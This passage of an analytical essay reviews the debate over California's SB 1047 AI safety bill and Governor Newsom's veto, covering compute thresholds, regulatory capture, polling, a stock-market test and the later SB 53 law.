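Other readers replied that this was no reason to raise the threshold. One compared it to a legal limit on enriched uranium, which shouldn't rise as enrichment plants improve, because a bomb still needs the same amount. Better training methods would even be a reason to lower the threshold, since a model could become dangerous with fewer operations. The comparison is fair if 10^26 operations is near the dangerous level, but nobody knew whether it was. Legislators had picked a number slightly above what was used to train the largest models of the day.

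One reader asked what would have happened if legislators had passed the same kind of law two or three years earlier, with a limit of 10^23 operations. The reader thought it would probably have killed Llama 2, handed money to OpenAI and Anthropic, and prevented dozens of safety papers that used Llama 2 in their experiments. The largest version of Llama 2 would have exceeded that limit. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 8 × 10^23 operations.

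Meta could still have tested and released Llama 2 if a law had covered it. But the model took less than a hundredth of the computing power in SB 1047's threshold, so Alexander's $3 million figure for testing would have added a lot to its cost. The example is a good argument against setting a low threshold and never raising it, but a weaker one against the amended bill, which set a minimum training cost of $100 million.

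Mowshowitz expected the $100 million floor to start exempting models that same year. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost between $70 million and $110 million, depending on the chips. By the reader's figures, $100 million in 2028 would buy sixteen times as much computing as in 2024, and each operation would achieve sixteen times as much. Mowshowitz took some comfort that larger companies would already have trained and tested bigger models. But even if those tests showed that models of that strength were dangerous, a developer that could train one for less than $100 million would still have been free to publish it. So Alexander's prediction that open release would eventually end fits the April text better than the final one.

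### Regulatory capture

Some readers suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape a law to hold back their competitors. According to Alexander, only Meta would have had to change its testing. One reader thought it looked as if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which kept their models closed, were getting a law that burdened their one open competitor. Another answered that Meta was not a small newcomer. A third pointed out that Meta had published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2, and someone replied that Google DeepMind's tests were of a different kind.

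When Alexander wrote his first post, he did not know of any position the big developers had taken on the bill. By the time of the veto, OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had supported it. Aaronson noted that his support for the bill put him at odds with OpenAI, his former employer. Alexander enjoyed watching three of the biggest companies prove the capture theory "exactly wrong".

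A reader replied that the companies' opposition was only one data point, and that they might have already felt safe from startups because of their data and the cost of training, and seen no reason to pay for further protection. The reply is right about the bill's effects, since a law can favor large companies that didn't ask for it. But readers had originally suspected the companies' motives, and the fact that two of the three supposed beneficiaries tried to stop the bill is evidence against that suspicion. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because it influenced the text and then cautiously supported the bill. Others suspected Musk of wanting to hurt his rivals in California. One reader answered that Musk had worried about AI safety for ten years and was also feuding with Wiener.

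### The bets

In the comments, Alexander offered to bet $1,000 on each of two of his predictions. The first was that, if the bill passed, Meta would release another open foundation model of the type the bill covered within four years. The second was that none of the four big AI companies would move its center of operations out of California in that time. He gave no comparable terms for his prediction about compliance costs.

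One reader offered to bet $250 against the prediction about Meta, but objected that Alexander would still win if Meta released Llama 4 and then held back Llama 5 because of the law. The reader proposed betting instead on whether an executive or company lawyer would say that the law had made them withhold or cripple an open model. The two exchanged at least an email, but the thread shows no agreement. A reader who expected companies to leave California declined the other bet, because a company could move its research elsewhere and keep its headquarters in the state.

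Meta's later behavior is a poor substitute for a settled bet on the bill's effects. Its largest open model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the bill's threshold. In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and held back a much larger one that was still in training. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta became more cautious without SB 1047, but if Newsom had signed the bill, critics could easily have blamed it for the same change.

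## How did Alexander and his readers react to Newsom's veto?

In his veto letter, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered too few models, whereas most critics had complained that it would burden too many developers. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

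Newsom also objected that the bill was too broad. It ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and he thought it imposed "stringent standards" on even the most basic functions of a large system. That misdescribes the bill, whose duties concerned training and releasing a model. A company that built a simple customer-service chatbot on somebody else's covered model would have had no safety tests to run. Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply, that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

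The objection about small models is better, because legislators had dropped the performance test that would have covered cheap, capable models. But restoring that test would have annoyed many of the people asking for a veto.

Newsom also agreed with Wiener about a good deal. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems but did not say how much analysis would be enough.

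### Alexander's explanation

Alexander responded in October 2024 with a post that told the supporters' side, based partly on anonymous sources among them. He called the veto letter "bullsh*t" and doubted that anyone really wanted to reject the bill because it exempted small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to big companies, and supporters had gladly given them.

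This seems right about the lobbying, but one of his own readers had a similar worry to Newsom's. The reader expected the threshold to push developers toward smaller, more efficient models, which would be easier to copy and spread. Another reader answered that models improve fairly reliably with more computing power and data, so a developer that stayed small would give up performance. The first reader agreed, but thought researchers would find other routes once a law closed the easy one. (This reader was glad of the veto and did not ask for a stricter bill.)

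One of Alexander's sources offered a kinder interpretation of the veto, suggesting that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Under this approach, if OpenAI trains a model and a legal company adapts it for paralegal work, the legal company should bear most of the responsibility. Alexander asked what happens when Meta trains a model and al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to comply with California regulations, adapts it for terrorism.

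That answer works well for terrorists, who were a large part of the reason for the bill, but it barely addresses Newsom's concern about law-abiding businesses that use AI for important decisions. One reader gave a reason to regulate models that applies to both groups. A weak system can do harm only with what its owner gives it, as when a self-driving car runs someone over. A more capable system, given internet access to read Wikipedia, might write a computer virus that its owner never imagined, so its intended use would be a poor guide to the risk.

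Alexander preferred what he called an ungenerous interpretation, that "Gavin Newsom is bad." He thought the governor had vetoed the bill for his donors. His main example was Ron Conway, a technology investor who had given $200,000 to fight the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom and helped organize the industry against it. Alexander wrote that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and he named two other wealthy opponents of the bill, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

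The donation and the recall campaign are verifiable, but Alexander only inferred that they caused the veto. He cited nobody who had heard Newsom connect them to the veto, and he admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway cared about the bill. The evidence fits another explanation just as well: a governor with friends in the technology industry hears their arguments more often than other people's and may come to believe them.

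He was more speculative about Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who also opposed the bill. He wondered whether her investments in AI, or a rivalry with Wiener over who would succeed her in Congress, had influenced her, though he called both ideas conspiratorial. A reader who followed his link about her suspiciously good returns found that they came from holding a few big technology stocks while such stocks did very well.

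Readers had their own theories about why Newsom vetoed the bill, with no more evidence than Alexander had. One thought Newsom feared being blamed in a future presidential campaign if the law failed to prevent a disaster. Another wondered whether Musk's endorsement had hurt the bill because Newsom disliked him.

Several readers also asked why the legislature did not override the veto, since the bill had passed with more than two-thirds of the votes cast in each house. But an override takes two-thirds of all members, including those who don't vote. In the Assembly that is 54 of 80, and the bill had won fewer than 50.

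### What voters thought

Alexander cited a poll in which Californians supported the bill by 62 percent to 25. Daniel Colson, who runs the pro-regulation think tank AI Policy Institute (AIPI), worked out the questions with Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had criticized the bill, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024). The main question listed the bill's requirements, then gave the opponents' case, based on fears for open-source AI and competition, and the supporters' case, based on fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The pollsters surveyed 1,018 likely voters in mid-September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. A majority in each party supported the bill, though only 53 percent of Republicans did.

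A rival poll from August had found 46 percent opposed and 28 percent in favor. Its question, printed in Adam Rosenblatt's memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), included the claims that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave the state, but no argument for the bill. The bill already contained the $100 million floor, so few small startups risked such fines. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the result, and a Democratic strategist quoted in The American Prospect was surprised that such a slanted question had produced only 46 percent opposition.

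The joint poll is much better evidence, and it suggests that AIPI had not inflated its earlier results very much. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reported 59 percent to 20 from an AIPI poll in July. AIPI's *Poll*, on the version that Anthropic wanted to change, found 65 percent to 25. Alexander's post used the 62 percent figure at first and about 65 percent at the end.

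However, both numbers overstate how firm the support was. In the joint poll, the split narrowed to 54 percent in favor and 28 percent against when voters were given more of the arguments, and to 48 and 33 percent when they were told which prominent people were on each side. One reader warned Alexander that 65 percent support on a technical subject could easily become 65 percent opposition once the industry started buying advertisements. AIPI itself says that voters care less about AI than about other political topics, which may be why Newsom could veto a popular bill with little political damage.

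### The stock-market test

Opponents had said SB 1047 would devastate the AI industry. Alexander pointed out that if investors had believed this, AI stocks should have jumped when Newsom vetoed the bill. He looked at Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft. On average they rose about 0.5 percent, and so did the NASDAQ.

Investors might have expected the veto already, in which case prices would hardly move. Alexander's answer was that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had still given the bill a 33 percent chance the day before. Share prices should therefore have included about a third of the expected damage, and the veto should have given it back. If p is the chance that the bill becomes law and L is the share of a company's value that the law would destroy, then

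rise after a veto ≈ p × L

If investors feared a 6 percent loss, the rise would be 0.33 × 6 percent, or about 2 percent. A feared loss of 30 percent would have produced a rise of about 10 percent, which would have been easy to see.

Smaller losses are harder to detect because share prices also move every day for other reasons. As a rough guess, suppose the average of these four stocks typically differs from the index by about 1 percentage point a day. A rise would then have to be about 2 points to stand out, which corresponds to a loss of 6 percent. The four companies were worth roughly $9 trillion, so the bill could have cost them $500 billion without a clear effect on one day's prices. Compliance costs of $1 billion, over three hundred times Alexander's guess for testing one model, would have moved their share prices by about 0.004 percent. Comparing the four with the NASDAQ also hides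 part of any effect, since three of them are among the largest companies in it.

The share-price test is good evidence that the bill would not have been a catastrophe for the biggest companies. It cannot support Alexander's view that the bill would cost little, and it provides very little evidence about startups, which have no share price. One reader worked at a startup that depended on Meta's open models and said that losing them would have been devastating. The staff celebrated the veto by putting Newsom's picture on the wall.

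Alexander had tried to account for startups by looking at Nvidia, which sells them chips and whose stock rose less than the NASDAQ that day. A reader replied that Nvidia was already selling every chip it could make, mostly to large companies like Amazon and Microsoft, so if the law had driven some startups out of business, other customers would have bought their chips.

Alexander cited a 35 percent jump in Uber's stock after California backed down over gig workers to show that a single state law can move share prices. The jump followed Proposition 22, a November 2020 ballot measure that let companies like Uber keep treating their drivers as contractors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists it among earlier votes on new technology. But Uber's shares rose only about 15 percent on the day after the vote. The 35 percent figure fits the gain over roughly a week, a period that also included the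 presidential election.

Even 15 percent is enough to show that state laws can affect stock prices, as Alexander argued. But Proposition 22 is a poor comparison for SB 1047, because it decided what Uber would pay for its main expense in one of its most important markets. As a reader noted, Uber was also losing money, so its value depended heavily on whether investors thought it would ever make a profit. SB 1047 would have added some costs to companies that were already very profitable.

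### Should supporters have compromised again?

The day after the veto, Ball argued in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024) that the bill had tried to do too much at once. Its rule that data centers must identify their customers was a major policy in itself, and hardly anyone had discussed it. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblower protection, or transparency, and expected something sensible to come of any of them.

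He worried that supporters would do the opposite. Some were talking about teaming up with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to support a much larger bill. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and thought it would turn AI safety into one more left-wing cause. He particularly feared rules for every use of AI, with a form to fill in whenever a business tried something new. He thought limiting such rules to important uses would not help much, because officials define importance so broadly that "critical infrastructure" includes casinos and ballparks.

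Alexander respected the offer but did not think much of it. He wrote that supporters had already watered the bill down, and that the big companies had ignored the concessions and lied about what was in it. He asked whether some hidden group of opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker version, and thought it was up to Ball to show that they existed. He also quoted someone he described as a socialist, who said, "That already was the compromise." He found that two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, had covered the bill more fairly than he expected. He thought his side could work with socialists, as the Allies had worked with the Soviet Union against the Nazis, and should take whichever deal was better.

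Many readers disliked this plan. Some thought that a cause with bipartisan support would lose half of that support if it became left-wing, and that a law confined to California would only send developers to Texas. One pointed out that the wartime alliance was followed by a Cold War that nearly destroyed the world. Another found that Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, had called for a regulator modeled on the FDA, an agency that Alexander has criticized for years.

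Supporters argued that the industry should have accepted SB 1047 because the next bill would be much worse for it. One reader replied that supporters would have sought more regulation even if Newsom had signed the bill, because no legislature can promise to stop regulating. In that case, the industry gained at least two years by fighting and lost nothing. This argument is strong if the demand for regulation stays the same either way, but a defeat can anger people and bring them new allies, as Alexander hoped.

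### Complaints about the post

Much of the comment thread was about Alexander's tone. One reader called the post possibly his "least charitable, most tribal" ever, and another came away more opposed to the bill than before. They objected that he made supporters look wise and brave, and opponents corrupt. One complained that he had not mentioned the objections of Andrew Ng or of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Ng had a reason for opposing the bill that was unrelated to donors, which was his concern for open source. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), a letter celebrating the veto, he wrote that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realized.

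Alexander's defenders pointed to the title, which promised only "our side", and to the introduction's link to his earlier post on the arguments. One said that nobody had demanded both sides when Alexander criticized things his critics also disliked. Alexander agreed that some opponents, including Ball, had been reasonable, but said he could not describe the fight accurately without mentioning that others had lied.

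This is a fair defense of leaving out the policy arguments. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about motives, because the post was about motives and Alexander had little evidence of Newsom's.

Readers also argued over Alexander's use of the word "trolls." He had written that Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, gave up about $20 million in AI company equity after trolls tried to present it as a conflict of interest. Readers replied that the equity might really have been a conflict of interest. Alexander then corrected the story in a footnote. Hendrycks had given up his stake in the AI safety company Gray Swan, which was worth far less. The $20 million was equity in Musk's xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down.

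Critics were right to question Hendrycks's stake in a company that might have profited from SB 1047, even if some of them only wanted to cause trouble. The bill would have created a market for safety testing and audits, and he had founded a group behind it. He responded in the best way available, by giving up the stake.

Readers who suspected Musk's motives complained that Alexander had ignored xAI's supposed base in Texas. He replied that xAI was based in California, and asked for an apology from a reader who had compared him to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried over the omission. Another reader added that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. Neither reply addressed one reader's belief that Musk was behind in AI and would gain from anything that slowed everyone down, although a law that also bound xAI would have been an uncertain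 way to catch up.

### What happened after the veto

Newsom had announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI, and Alexander compared the governor's search for better rules to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer. He was especially suspicious of Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, who had attacked SB 1047 without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm campaigning against the bill, had backed her startup. The group did publish a report, on June 17, 2025, according to a press release from Wiener's office. The report favored transparency, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of dangerous incidents. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, included all three and, according to the press release, would also write the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

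| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
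| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Alexander correctly predicted that Newsom had no plan to regulate small models. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had called a source of false security, and it exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. This is strong evidence that model size was not Newsom's main concern. It does not show that donors were behind the veto, because a governor who sincerely thought SB 1047 too strict would also have preferred SB 53.

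Alexander was wrong that the veto would leave everything unregulated, except perhaps for the first year. He had also told supporters to expect a real victory the next year or soon after, and SB 53 gave them about half of one. It requires companies to publish and follow a safety policy, which is roughly what Mowshowitz had called the core of SB 1047, but it omits the duty of care that gave the older bill most of its force.

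Ball's advice held up better, since SB 53 includes two of the three smaller ideas he had suggested, transparency and whistleblower protection. Newsom turned out to be the hidden opponent Alexander had asked about, one who would accept a weaker bill. Still, SB 53 may have looked moderate only because SB 1047 had come first, so the earlier fight was not necessarily a mistake.

GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) quotes an Anthropic official who said that New York had also advanced a robust safety law in 2025 and that Illinois had just enacted the strongest one yet. Some readers had suggested taking the issue directly to Californian voters, since a governor cannot veto a ballot measure. By December 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, there were two competing proposals on chatbots, one of them from OpenAI.

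The supporters' warning that later bills would be tougher on the industry looks more plausible for bills in Congress. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require companies to take part in a federal testing program before releasing advanced models. Congress had not passed it by December 2026.
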